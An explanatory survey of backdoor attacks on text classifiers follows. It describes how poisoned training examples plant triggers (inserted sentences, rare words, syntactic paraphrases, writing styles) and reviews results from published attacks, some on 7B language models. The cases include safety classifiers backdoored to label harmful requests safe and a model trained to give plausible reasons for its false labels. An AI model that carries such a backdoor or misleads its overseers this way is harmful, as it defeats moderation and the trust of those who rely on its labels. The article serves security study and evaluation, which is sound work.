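# Backdoor attacks on text classifiers as a security threat

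## What a backdoor in a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels mail as spam or not spam, a toxicity detector labels comments as abusive or acceptable, and a sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a classifier during training. It makes the classifier return a label the attacker chose, called the target label, when the text contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The classifier works as its owner expects on all other text. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style of writing. A spammer would choose "not spam" as the target label, and someone who posts abuse would choose "acceptable".

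Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds these programs, have published attacks of this kind since 2019. They typically report that the backdoor works almost every time and barely affects accuracy on ordinary text, and they conclude that NLP models are highly susceptible and the threat is insidious. Judging that conclusion requires first understanding how a backdoor works, and then considering much more than its success rate.

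### How a classifier learns its labels

Developers train a text classifier on texts with their correct labels instead of writing its rules by hand. The training algorithm finds which features of the text go with which label. Older spam filters are a simple example. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how SpamBayes, a popular mail filter of the time, gives every word a score. If the training mail holds equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, a word's raw score is the share of messages containing it that are spam, so a word found in 90 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones scores 0.9. To classify a new message, the filter combines the scores of its most telling words. Anyone who can add messages to the training mail can therefore change the scores.

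Modern classifiers are neural networks, which replace the table of word scores with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the model's outputs $F_\theta(x_i)$ agree as closely as possible with the labels $y_i$ across all the training examples:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(F_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. After training, the developers measure accuracy on examples they held out. For most users, this test is the main evidence that the model works, and sometimes the only evidence.

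Few developers now train a text classifier from scratch. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes the usual practice, which has two steps. In pre-training, someone with a lot of computing power trains a general language model on a large body of unlabelled text, producing a file of weights that others can download. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples for the task at hand. SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, has only 6,920 training examples. Very often, the owner of the finished classifier made neither the dataset nor the starting weights it depends on.

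### One film review, from training to use

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) gives a clear worked example. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word. Dai and Chen trained theirs on 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. In one of the negative reviews, the writer wants two hours of life back and advises readers to wait for the video.

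The attacker inserts the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" into the middle of this review and changes its label from negative to positive, even though the text still criticizes the film. The review is now a poisoned example, which is a training example that an attacker has altered or added to plant a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples in the training set. At the 1% rate that Dai and Chen highlight, the attacker poisons about a hundred reviews.

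In the training data, thousands of honest reviews that complain about wasted hours are labeled negative. The hundred poisoned reviews contain similar complaints but are labeled positive, and they differ from the honest ones in containing the sentence about the 3D movie. The weights that best fit all the reviews tie this sentence to the positive label. The owner, unaware of the poisoning, tests the model on another 10,000 reviews, none of which contains the trigger. Its accuracy is within two percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data, and the owner deploys it.

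The model then labels a new negative review of another film as negative. If the attacker adds the trigger sentence to the same review where it reads naturally, the label will usually flip to positive. The attacker needs to know only which sentence to add, not the model's weights or training procedure.

### The formal set-up

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, write the same procedure in general terms. Let the clean training set contain $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of a text and its correct label. The attacker picks a subset $I$ of them, a function $t$ that puts the trigger into a text, and a target label $y^*$. Each chosen pair $(x_j, y_j)$ gives way to $(t(x_j), y^*)$, and the victim trains on the mixture:

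$$D' = \{(x_i, y_i) : i \notin I\} \cup \{(t(x_j), y^*) : j \in I\}$$

The poisoning rate is $|I|/N$. (Dai and Chen add their poisoned reviews to the originals instead of replacing them, which at 1% makes next to no difference to the rate.) The attack succeeds if the resulting model $F$ meets two conditions on new text whose true label is $y$:

$$F(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad F(t(x)) = y^*$$

This is still the standard formulation; *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a recent paper on defences, opens with an equivalent one.

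Nothing in the training algorithm has to change for this to work. The sum that training minimises simply splits into two parts, one over the clean pairs and one over the poisoned pairs:

$$\sum_{i \notin I} L(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j \in I} L(F_\theta(t(x_j)), y^*)$$

A model could make the second part small by memorising each poisoned text separately, which would not help the attacker. It has a backdoor if it instead learns to predict $y^*$ from whatever $t$ leaves in the text, because this carries over to texts outside the training set.

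The function $t$ can rephrase a text instead of inserting something into it. Qi and colleagues use a syntactic trigger, a rare sentence structure that a paraphrasing program imposes on the text, so the trigger can't be identified from any single word. For example, the program changes "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", where the opening subordinate clause is the trigger.

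Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned texts are mislabeled. The film example is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned reviews have false labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct and a person checking them would find nothing wrong.

Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack by its clean accuracy and attack success rate, and an attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns the target label. It counts only inputs whose true label is different, as *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) specifies. If the target label is positive, a positive review that is still classified as positive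 after the trigger is added is no evidence of a backdoor.

### Poisoning, adversarial examples and malicious code

It is easy to confuse backdoors with other attacks on machine learning, and the differences decide which precautions are of any use.

Some poisoning aims only to make a model worse. Nelson and colleagues studied an attack in which SpamBayes users receive junk mail stuffed with ordinary English words. Once the filter trained on this mail as spam, it gave those words high spam scores, and legitimate messages began to disappear from the inbox. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers can usually detect this kind of poisoning by watching the ordinary performance figures. A backdoor leaves those figures roughly unchanged, but it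 is harder to carry out. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and then get text containing it to the finished model.

To create an adversarial example, an attacker takes an honestly trained model and looks for small changes to an input that make it err. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a backdoor is something the attacker put there. Qi and colleagues add that an adversarial attacker generally has to find a new change for each input, while a backdoor attacker chooses one trigger in advance and reuses it. However, Gu and colleagues also mention universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that fool an honestly trained model on many different images. A fixed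 change that reliably flips labels therefore does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor, so experiments on backdoors need a clean model for comparison.

Malicious code in a model file is a different problem again. Some file formats for models can hold program instructions that run when a user loads the file, and those instructions can do what any malware does, such as stealing passwords. Kurita and colleagues liken the download of untrusted weights to the running of untrusted software, and as a warning the comparison is fair. But a backdoor of the kind they study contains no instructions. Gu and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment. An attacker would ideally bolt a second network onto the first, to detect the trigger and override the output. Since the user normally fixes the model's architecture, the attacker has to fold the detector into the existing weights instead. The resulting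 file has the same structure as an honest one and differs only in the values of its numbers. A malware scanner has nothing to find there, and a file format that cannot hold code, which does prevent the malware, does nothing about the backdoor. (NIST also lists "architectural" backdoors, which do alter a model's structure. They require access to the model's design or to the place where it is trained.)

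### Where the idea came from

The first backdoor attacks were on images. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to misread any digit with a bright pixel in the corner. They also trained a traffic-sign detector to mistake stop signs with a small sticker for speed-limit signs, and it made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, on which they had put a yellow Post-it note. Triggers are harder to design for text because a small change can alter the meaning. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) points out that one extra letter turns "not" into "knot" and may reverse a sentence, whereas a pixel in the corner doesn't change what a picture shows. Dai and Chen's work on film reviews came in 2019, and Qi and colleagues regard it as the first study specifically on backdoors in text. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues put backdoors into pre-trained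 weights and found that they could survive the victim's own fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues tried triggers at the level of characters, words and sentences. The syntactic trigger followed in 2021. Since then, as *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) recounts, researchers have moved on to writing style as a trigger and to models that generate text. The early attacks are still in use. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) tests its defence against inserted words, an inserted phrase and the syntactic trigger of 2021.

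### The argument from these attacks

Qi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that backdoors in text have "significant insidiousness and harmfulness", and others in the field say much the same. The full argument for this conclusion needs six premises.

1. **Triggered inputs nearly always get the attacker's label.** The attack success rate measures this directly, and it is the result that the papers put first.
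2. **The trigger is the cause.** A rewritten or padded review may confuse a clean model too, in which case part of the measured success has nothing to do with a backdoor.
3. **Models learn triggers from few examples.** What counts as few varies a great deal. Dai and Chen highlight a poisoning rate of 1%, while Qi and colleagues settled on rates of 20% to 30%.
4. **Attackers can place those examples.** Experiments generally assume this. Chen and colleagues, for instance, give their attacker complete control over how the poisoned dataset is made. NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, precisely because they require control over training, although it does list documented cases, among them large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter.
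5. **Users do not notice.** They would have to miss the poisoned examples in the data, the backdoor in the finished model, and the odd text that sets it off.
6. **Defences do not reliably help.** If a routine step such as further training on clean data removed most backdoors, a high success rate before that step would matter much less.

These are supposed to imply that text classifiers are highly susceptible to backdoors, and that because neither testing nor repair can ensure that a suspect model has no backdoor, trust has to rest on provenance, meaning a record of where the data or the model came from and what was done to it.

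The first three premises describe how models behave in a laboratory. They could all be true while real attacks remained rare, because an attacker without access to the training data or the weights cannot exploit that behavior. The case for a practical threat depends on the other three premises, which an attack success rate does not measure.

Before the attacks on text classifiers appeared, Gu and colleagues recommended that users obtain models from trusted sources and that repositories require digital signatures. Qi and colleagues want a trusted third party to publish signed datasets and models, which they think "might fundamentally solve" the problem, though they concede in a footnote that new kinds of attack will keep appearing. Even if all six premises are granted, the argument for relying on provenance also needs the premise that the file was clean when it was signed. A signature shows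 who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a publisher can sign a poisoned dataset without knowing it is poisoned.

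## What the experiments found

Papers on backdoors use the attack success rate as evidence that triggered inputs nearly always get the attacker's label, and clean accuracy as evidence that the model otherwise behaves normally. Both are simple counts, though the attack success rate is easy to get wrong.

### How to score an attack

Let $T$ be a test set of texts $x$ with true labels $y$. As before, $F$ is the backdoored model, $t$ the function that adds the trigger and $y^*$ the target label. Then

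$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T : F(x) = y\}|}{|T|}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T : y \neq y^*,\ F(t(x)) = y^*\}|}{|\{(x,y) \in T : y \neq y^*\}|}$$

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in a spam filter, with "not spam" as the target label, and a tester has ten messages, four legitimate and six spam.

| Message | True label | Filter's label without trigger | Filter's label with trigger |
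|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| 5 | spam | not spam | not spam |
| 6 to 9 | spam | spam | not spam |
| 10 | spam | spam | spam |

Without the trigger the filter gets nine of the ten messages right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. With the trigger, five of the six spam messages come out as "not spam", so the attack success rate is 5/6, or 83%. Including the four legitimate messages, which already belong to the target class, would raise the result to 9/10. A filter that ignored the trigger altogether would score 5/10 on the mistaken count and 1/6 on the correct one. (That last sixth is message 5, which the filter gets wrong anyway. The attack success rate credits the trigger with such errors too.)

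When there are more than two labels, an attack succeeds only if it changes the classifier's prediction to the target label. If the target is "world news", a triggered sports story classified as "business" is an error, but the attacker gains nothing from it. Clean accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a model trained on the same data without the poison.

### A fixed sentence in film reviews

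Dai and Chen tried three versions of their sentence about the 3D movie, with 5, 10 and 15 words, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%. They inserted each version into 300 negative test reviews and averaged the results over five runs. At 0.5%, which is 50 poisoned reviews, the shortest sentence flipped 57.52% of the test reviews and the longest 78.44%. At 1%, the success rates ranged from 81.96% to 95.47%, and only the 15-word sentence reached the "around 95%" reported in their abstract. At 2% and above, every version flipped more than 96% of the test reviews. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 83.49% and 84.43%, compared with 84.50% for the clean model.

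These results are strong, but they cover only one small network on one task. Supporting the broader claim about NLP models required tests on more victims (the field's word for the models under attack) and more kinds of text.

### Hidden Killer

In 2021, Qi and colleagues sought a backdoor trigger that would be harder to notice and filter out. An inserted sentence or rare word often reads oddly in a review, and a filter that looks for odd words can remove it. Their syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, so it adds no out-of-place words. They paraphrased the chosen texts to fit that structure, then discarded versions that repeated words or that a language model rated as very improbable.

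They ran the attack on three datasets:

- **SST-2**, the film-review sentences, with 1,821 sentences for testing. The target label was "positive".
- **OLID**, a collection of posts that annotators marked as offensive or not offensive, with 11,916 for training and 859 for testing. The target was "not offensive", the label a person posting abuse would want.
- **AG's News**, news items on four topics, with 108,000 for training and 7,600 for testing. The target was "world".

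Qi and colleagues attacked two models. The first was a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The second was BERT, a pre-trained language model that Google released in 2018 and that became a common starting point for text classifiers. They tested BERT both when the victim uses the backdoored model immediately and when the victim first trains it further on clean data, a step called clean fine-tuning.

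The experiments compared the syntactic trigger with three earlier attacks. BadNet, a text version of the image attack by Gu and colleagues, scatters rare words through the text. RIPPLES, by Kurita and colleagues, also uses rare words but changes the training procedure to help the backdoor survive clean fine-tuning, so the experiments include it only in that setting. InsertSent, by Dai and Chen, inserts a fixed sentence.

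The poisoning rate was 20% for the BiLSTM and for BERT used immediately, and 30% for BERT first fine-tuned on clean data. At 20%, the attacker controls 1,384 of the 6,920 training sentences in SST-2 and 21,600 of the news items. Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Victim | Attack | SST-2 | OLID | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | None | – / 78.97 | – / 77.65 | – / 90.22 |
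| | Syntactic | 93.08 / 76.66 | 98.38 / 77.99 | 98.49 / 89.28 |
| | BadNet | 94.05 / 76.88 | 98.22 / 77.76 | 95.96 / 90.39 |
| | InsertSent | 98.79 / 78.63 | 99.83 / 77.18 | 100 / 88.30 |
| BERT, immediate use | None | – / 92.20 | – / 82.88 | – / 94.45 |
| | Syntactic | 98.18 / 90.93 | 99.19 / 82.54 | 99.92 / 94.09 |
| | BadNet | 100 / 90.88 | 100 / 81.96 | 100 / 93.97 |
| | InsertSent | 100 / 90.82 | 100 / 82.90 | 100 / 94.34 |
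| BERT, after clean fine-tuning | None | – / 92.20 | – / 82.88 | – / 94.45 |
| | Syntactic | 91.53 / 91.60 | 99.03 / 81.26 | 99.52 / 94.32 |
| | BadNet | 99.89 / 91.54 | 99.35 / 81.72 | 94.18 / 94.18 |
| | InsertSent | 99.67 / 91.70 | 100 / 82.58 | 99.87 / 94.40 |
| | RIPPLES | 100 / 92.10 | 99.65 / 80.46 | 98.90 / 91.70 |

On SST-2, BERT labeled 98.18% of the paraphrased negative sentences as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 92.20% to 90.93%, or about 23 more mistakes in 1,821. The BiLSTM labeled 93.08% of the paraphrased sentences as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 78.97% to 76.66%. Every attack in the table succeeded at least 91.53% of the time. The syntactic trigger averaged 97.5% over its nine results, and the fixed sentence did slightly better, with a success rate of at least 98.79% in every test.

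The small loss of accuracy is partly a product of the design. Qi and colleagues used separate validation data to search for the poisoning rate that made the attack succeed most often while accuracy fell by less than 2%. The table therefore shows that the attack can work at some rate with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that poisoning is harmless to accuracy in general. When the researchers raised the rate on SST-2, accuracy tended to fall, and at very high rates the attack success rate fluctuated or fell too. Even with the tuning, some losses on the test data exceeded two points, such as 2.31 for the BiLSTM on SST-2 and 2.75 for RIPPLES on AG's News.

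### What Qi and colleagues inferred

From the table alone, Qi and colleagues concluded that all the attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on average with little effect on clean accuracy, "which demonstrates the vulnerability of NLP models to backdoor attacks". This fairly limited conclusion is reasonable for these models, given that the attacker controlled a fifth or more of the training data.

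The stronger conclusion, "significant insidiousness and harmfulness", appears in the abstract and also rests on further experiments, in which annotators mostly failed to pick out the paraphrased sentences and a filter for odd words barely affected the attack. The introduction is a little more careful, referring to the insidiousness and harmfulness that such attacks "may have". The experiments bear on insidiousness but not on harmfulness, since none of them measures the harm a wrong label does or tests how an attacker would get 1,384 sentences into somebody else's training set.

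Qi and colleagues also suggest that more powerful models "might be more susceptible". They suspected that the BiLSTM did worse on SST-2 because it was worse at recognising sentence structure. To check, they froze each victim model and trained a small classifier on top of it to tell paraphrased sentences from originals. It was right 78.4% of the time with the BiLSTM, 96.58% with BERT and 93.23% with BERT after clean fine-tuning. They describe these figures as proportional to the attack success rates and take them as proof. But the two sets of figures don't rank the models in the same order. BERT after clean fine-tuning has the lowest attack success rate of the three on SST-2, 91.53%, but comes second on the recognition test. The prediction is still reasonable, and experiments on larger models can test it directly.

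### Newer models

A BiLSTM and the 2018 BERT are old models now, but the findings have hardly changed. *Backdoor attacks in text classification* (Eralp and Gürsoy, 2026), a survey chapter that includes its own experiments, again reports high success rates with clean accuracy preserved. Papers that name their models and settings provide more useful evidence. Most of them attack a model only to test a defence on it, so the relevant figures here are the ones the researchers measured before applying any defence.

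Some recent papers repeat the older experiments almost exactly. *BadLLM-TG* attacked BERT at a poisoning rate of 20% on SST-2, AG's News and HSOL, a set of social media posts for detecting hate speech. Its attacks succeeded 93.29% of the time on average. The weakest attack, which used biblical style as the trigger, succeeded 70.11% of the time on SST-2. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* used the same three datasets and tested the open language models Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2 as well as BERT. Those three models have about seven billion weights each, compared with BERT's 110 million. It poisoned 10% of the texts outside the target class, which is about 5% of all training texts when there are two classes of equal size and 7.5% when there are four.

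That paper also checked the success rates by measuring accuracy with the trigger in every test text, including those that belong to the target class. A perfectly backdoored model always predicts the target label, so its accuracy is 50% with two equally sized classes and 25% with four. BERT with a rare-word trigger scored 49.98% on hate speech and 25.10% on news.

Other papers attack instruction-tuned language models, which are trained to follow written instructions and are now often used as classifiers. Instead of training a classifier with a fixed set of outputs, a developer asks the model to classify a text using one of the permitted labels. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, consider services that moderate content, route support requests or annotate data, where the categories change too fast to retrain a conventional classifier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct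 and Mistral-7B-Instruct on data with a poisoning rate of 10%. The five tasks covered film reviews (two tasks), news topics, the type of answer a question calls for (the TREC dataset) and toxic comments. They ran each attack three times with different random seeds.

In the toxicity task, Liu and Zou chose "toxic" as the target label, so an attacker who could get the trigger into harmless comments could get them flagged, but could not use the backdoor to let abuse through. The attack worked at least 98.7% of the time. These classifiers can also give a reason for each label. In a separate test on news, Liu and Zou trained the backdoored Qwen model to give plausible reasons for its false labels, and the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time.

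*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses a poisoning rate of 1% in its main experiments and rates from 0.5% to 10% in another. It compares a new trigger, an emotional writing style, with rare words, fixed phrases and two versions of the syntactic trigger. It mainly attacks four 7B models, but also tests the emotional trigger on later models, including Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B. In a smaller experiment closer to a security application, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. Their trigger was the name of one user, "Alice", and the poisoned data labeled her malicious alerts as benign.

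| Work | Models | Task | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadLLM-TG* | BERT | Sentiment, hate speech, news topic | 20% | 70.11–100 | 89.08–94.32 |
| *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning* | BERT, DistilBERT | Sentiment, hate speech, news topic | 10% of non-target texts | 94.85–100 | 89.40–95.57 |
| *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning* | Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B | Sentiment, hate speech, news topic | 10% of non-target texts | 71.68–99.84 | 89.70–96.38 |
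| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* | Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | News topic, question type | 1% | 56.30–100 | 86.20–97.80 |
| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (emotional trigger only) | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3 8B | News topic | 0.5%, 5%, 10% | 99.95–100 | 95.30–95.65 |
| Liu and Zou | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Sentiment, news topic, question type, toxicity | 10% | 98.7–100 | 84.0–96.8 |
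| Karlsen and Eilertsen | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B | Security alerts | 9% | 100 | 82.7 |

Attacks still usually have a high success rate, and the syntactic trigger from 2021 remains effective. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it caused all four 7B models in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* to assign between 99.30% and 100% of triggered news items to the target topic. There is little support for the prediction that better models would be more vulnerable. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning*, the syntactic trigger worked on 94.85% of SST-2 sentences with BERT and on 93.09% to 97.15% with the 7B models, although BERT's rate was already so high that it left little room for an increase.

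### Where the pattern breaks

Rare-word triggers worked less often on the larger models. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning*, they worked at least 99.87% of the time on BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, but averaged 88.5% on the three 7B models, with a low of 71.68% for Qwen2 on hate speech. The syntactic trigger averaged 98.2% on the same three models. In 2021 experiments on BERT, by contrast, rare words beat the syntactic trigger on all three datasets before clean fine-tuning.

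The training settings seem to matter a good deal, and model size probably doesn't explain the difference. The smaller models had all their weights trained, whereas the 7B models were trained with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, here about 0.3% of the total. But Liu and Zou also used LoRA on 7B models, with a higher poisoning rate and a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times as large, and their rare-word attacks all succeeded more than 99% of the time. An attacker who only supplies data can't choose the training settings.

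Poisoned models are sometimes less accurate on ordinary text too, though the poison may not be the cause. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, a clean Mistral 7B classified 95.30% of news items correctly. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its accuracy fell to 89.85% with a rare-word trigger, which worked only 59.20% of the time, and to 86.20% with a fixed phrase, which worked 98.65% of the time. An owner who knew the model's usual accuracy would notice a loss of nine points. But with the emotional trigger, accuracy was 90.20% at a poisoning rate of 1% and above 94% at 0.5%, 5% and 10%. On the question dataset, the clean Mistral did worse than six of its seven poisoned versions. This pattern looks more like unstable training than a necessary effect of poisoning.

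The 100% attack success rate on security alerts deserves the most suspicion. Karlsen and Eilertsen report that clean training gave Llama an accuracy of 96% and Qwen 86%, and that both poisoned models scored 82.7%. Of the 1,000 ordinary alerts, 850 were benign, so a program that called every alert benign would score about 85%. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen scored 17.3% and never called one of Alice's malicious alerts benign. Since 17.3 and 82.7 add up to 100, Qwen probably called everything malicious before fine-tuning, and the two poisoned models probably called everything benign. If so, the name "Alice" had nothing to do with the attack success rate. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not break the accuracy down by class, which would show whether this happened.

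All the attacks in the table are dirty-label attacks. Clean-label attacks have had more mixed results. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, a writing-style trigger had no success on a hate speech dataset at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and succeeded about 60% of the time at 10%, even though the method selects the texts to poison with some care. On long film reviews, the same trigger succeeded nearly 100% of the time at a rate of 1% or 2%. Clean accuracy was around 90% throughout.

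ProAttack, another clean-label attack, does much better. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, it came close to 100% in most combinations of five datasets and five language models. But its trigger is the prompt, the instruction the operator adds to each text. Someone who only sends messages to a moderation system does not normally choose that prompt, so the attacker has to get the operator to adopt it, for instance by publishing it as a template.

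None of the models in the table has more than eight billion weights. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The poisoning rate was 10% for most of them and 1% or 5% for the rest. Some of these models label messages "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger makes them label harmful requests safe. The paper reports high attack success rates and negligible losses on clean tasks. Those tasks test general knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show how well the models still tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Some of the backdoored models also scored very differently from normal on a test of truthfulness.

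## What the attack success rate leaves out

A high attack success rate is evidence that the trigger caused the misclassifications only if a classifier without the backdoor would have labeled the same texts correctly. This is easy to believe when the trigger is a nonsense word added to an otherwise unchanged review, but harder to believe when a program has rewritten the whole sentence.

### Subtracting a clean model's errors

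The obvious control is a clean model. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose training one model on clean data and another of the same type on poisoned data, then running the same triggered test texts through both. They call the gap between the two results the attack success rate difference. If $F_p$ is the backdoored model, $F_c$ the clean one and $T^*$ the set of triggered texts from outside the target class, then

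$$\text{difference} = \text{ASR}(F_p, T^*) - \text{ASR}(F_c, T^*)$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. Take the earlier example of six triggered spam messages, five of which got past the backdoored filter. If a filter trained on clean mail lets two of the same six through, the difference is 5/6 minus 2/6, or 50 percentage points.

Shen and colleagues applied this to rare words, the syntactic trigger and writing styles. The style trigger comes from *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a companion to *Hidden Killer* by several of the same researchers. A program rewrites each text in a style such as romantic poetry or biblical prose. The hate speech dataset consists of forum posts labeled "hateful" or "clean", and the attack's target label is "clean". Figures are in per cent, and differences are in percentage points.

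| Trigger | Dataset | Model | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | SST-2 | BERT | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Rare words | OLID | BERT | 8.24 | 100 | 91.76 |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | BiLSTM | 47.59 | 93.08 | 45.49 |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | BERT | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Syntactic | OLID | BiLSTM | 5.34 | 98.38 | 93.04 |
| Syntactic | OLID | BERT | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
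| Syntactic | AG's News | BiLSTM | 4.82 | 98.49 | 93.67 |
| Syntactic | AG's News | BERT | 6.02 | 99.92 | 93.90 |
| Poetry | SST-2 | BERT | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 |
| Poetry | AG's News | BERT | 82.27 | 95.64 | 13.37 |
| Poetry | Hate speech | BERT | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |

One entry differs from *Hidden Killer*. For the backdoored BERT on AG's News, Shen and colleagues give the success rate as 94.09, which is the model's clean accuracy. The correct rate is 99.92, which raises the difference from 88.07 to 93.90. Their appendix also mistakenly repeats the differences for biblical style under all four writing styles, so poetry on hate speech appears as 0.12 instead of 1.49. Their main results are the ones to use.

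In the last row of the table, clean BERT misclassifies 88.55% of hateful posts rewritten as poetry, and poisoning adds only a point and a half. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the misclassifications in these stealthier attacks do not come from the trigger. Their figures for writing styles support that conclusion, but most of their figures for the syntactic trigger do not. On OLID and AG's News, clean models gave the target label to at most about 6% of paraphrased texts. They call an overestimate "significant" when the clean model's rate is more than a quarter of the backdoored model's, and BERT on SST-2 barely meets that test, with a ratio of 25.9%. The exception is the BiLSTM on SST-2, where the clean model's errors amount to half of the reported success.

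### Why a clean model gets these texts wrong

Some rewritten texts are unlike anything in the training data. *Hidden Killer* gives an example in which a reviewer complains that a film was made with as little wit and professionalism as possible. The program's rewrite ends "it was for a slummy Hollywood caper flick". This is still a complaint, but no reviewer would put it that way, and a model trained on ordinary reviews may well misclassify it.

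Shen and colleagues estimated how often this happens by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. They flagged 21.1% of the SST-2 test sentences rewritten as poetry as unusual. Clean BERT mislabeled 79.45% of the poetry versions. Even if BERT mislabeled every flagged sentence, those sentences would account for little more than a quarter of its errors.

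Shen and colleagues' other explanation is that rewriting a sentence can change its correct label. For example, the attacker's label for the rewritten sentence "this is the great work of polanski" is positive. A clean model that labels it positive is correct, but the attack success rate counts this as a successful attack. They found such cases by searching automatically for mislabeled examples and then reading the results. They print four, but don't include the original sentences or estimate how common the problem is. The attacker's label is positive for two of the four and negative for the other two, which is odd for an attack with a single target label.

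*Mind the Style of Text!* offers better evidence, from an experiment on adversarial examples. The researchers rewrote SST-2 sentences until a clean model changed its prediction, making up to 50 attempts per sentence. They then drew 200 successful rewrites for each method and had three annotators vote on whether the sentiment was still the same. It was the same in only 43% of the syntactic paraphrases and 49.5% of the style rewrites, so the model was right to change its prediction in more than half of the cases for each method. These figures cover only rewrites that changed the model's prediction, so they don't show how often paraphrases in general change the sentiment.

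If the same proportion applied to the syntactic trigger on SST-2, about 14 or 15 of every 100 paraphrased negative sentences would no longer be negative. This is a rough estimate, because the backdoor attack does not make repeated attempts. The attack success rate would also count those sentences as successes when the backdoored model labels them positive, but an attacker who wants a scathing review classified as positive gains nothing if the paraphrasing program turns it into praise. Subtraction corrects for this, though a more direct remedy would be to have people relabel the triggered texts and discard any whose correct label has changed.

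### What subtraction hides

The attack success rate difference is also flawed, because it can never exceed 100 minus the clean model's rate. With the syntactic trigger on SST-2, a perfect backdoor would score 74.54, and the attack scored 72.72. A difference well below 100 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor is weak.

The same figures allow another calculation, which Shen and colleagues do not make. Take only the triggered texts that the clean model got right, and ask how many of them the backdoored model gets wrong. Let $c$ be the clean model's rate and $p$ the backdoored model's, both as fractions. The two models can share at most $c$ of the errors, so the backdoored model must make at least $p - c$ errors on texts that the clean model got right. With two classes, those texts are $1 - c$ of the total. The share of them that the backdoored model gets wrong is therefore at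 least

$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

In the spam example, the clean filter caught four of the six triggered messages and let two through. The backdoored filter let five through. At most two of those five had also passed the clean filter, so the backdoored filter let through at least three of the four messages the clean filter caught, or at least 75%.

For BERT on SST-2 with the syntactic trigger, the result is 72.72/74.54, or about 97.6%. The backdoored model gave the attacker's label to nearly every sentence that a clean model still classified correctly after paraphrasing. For the BiLSTM on the same dataset, the difference is only 45.49 points, but the share is at least 86.8%. Even for poetry on SST-2, where the difference is 13.90 points, the share is at least 67.6%.

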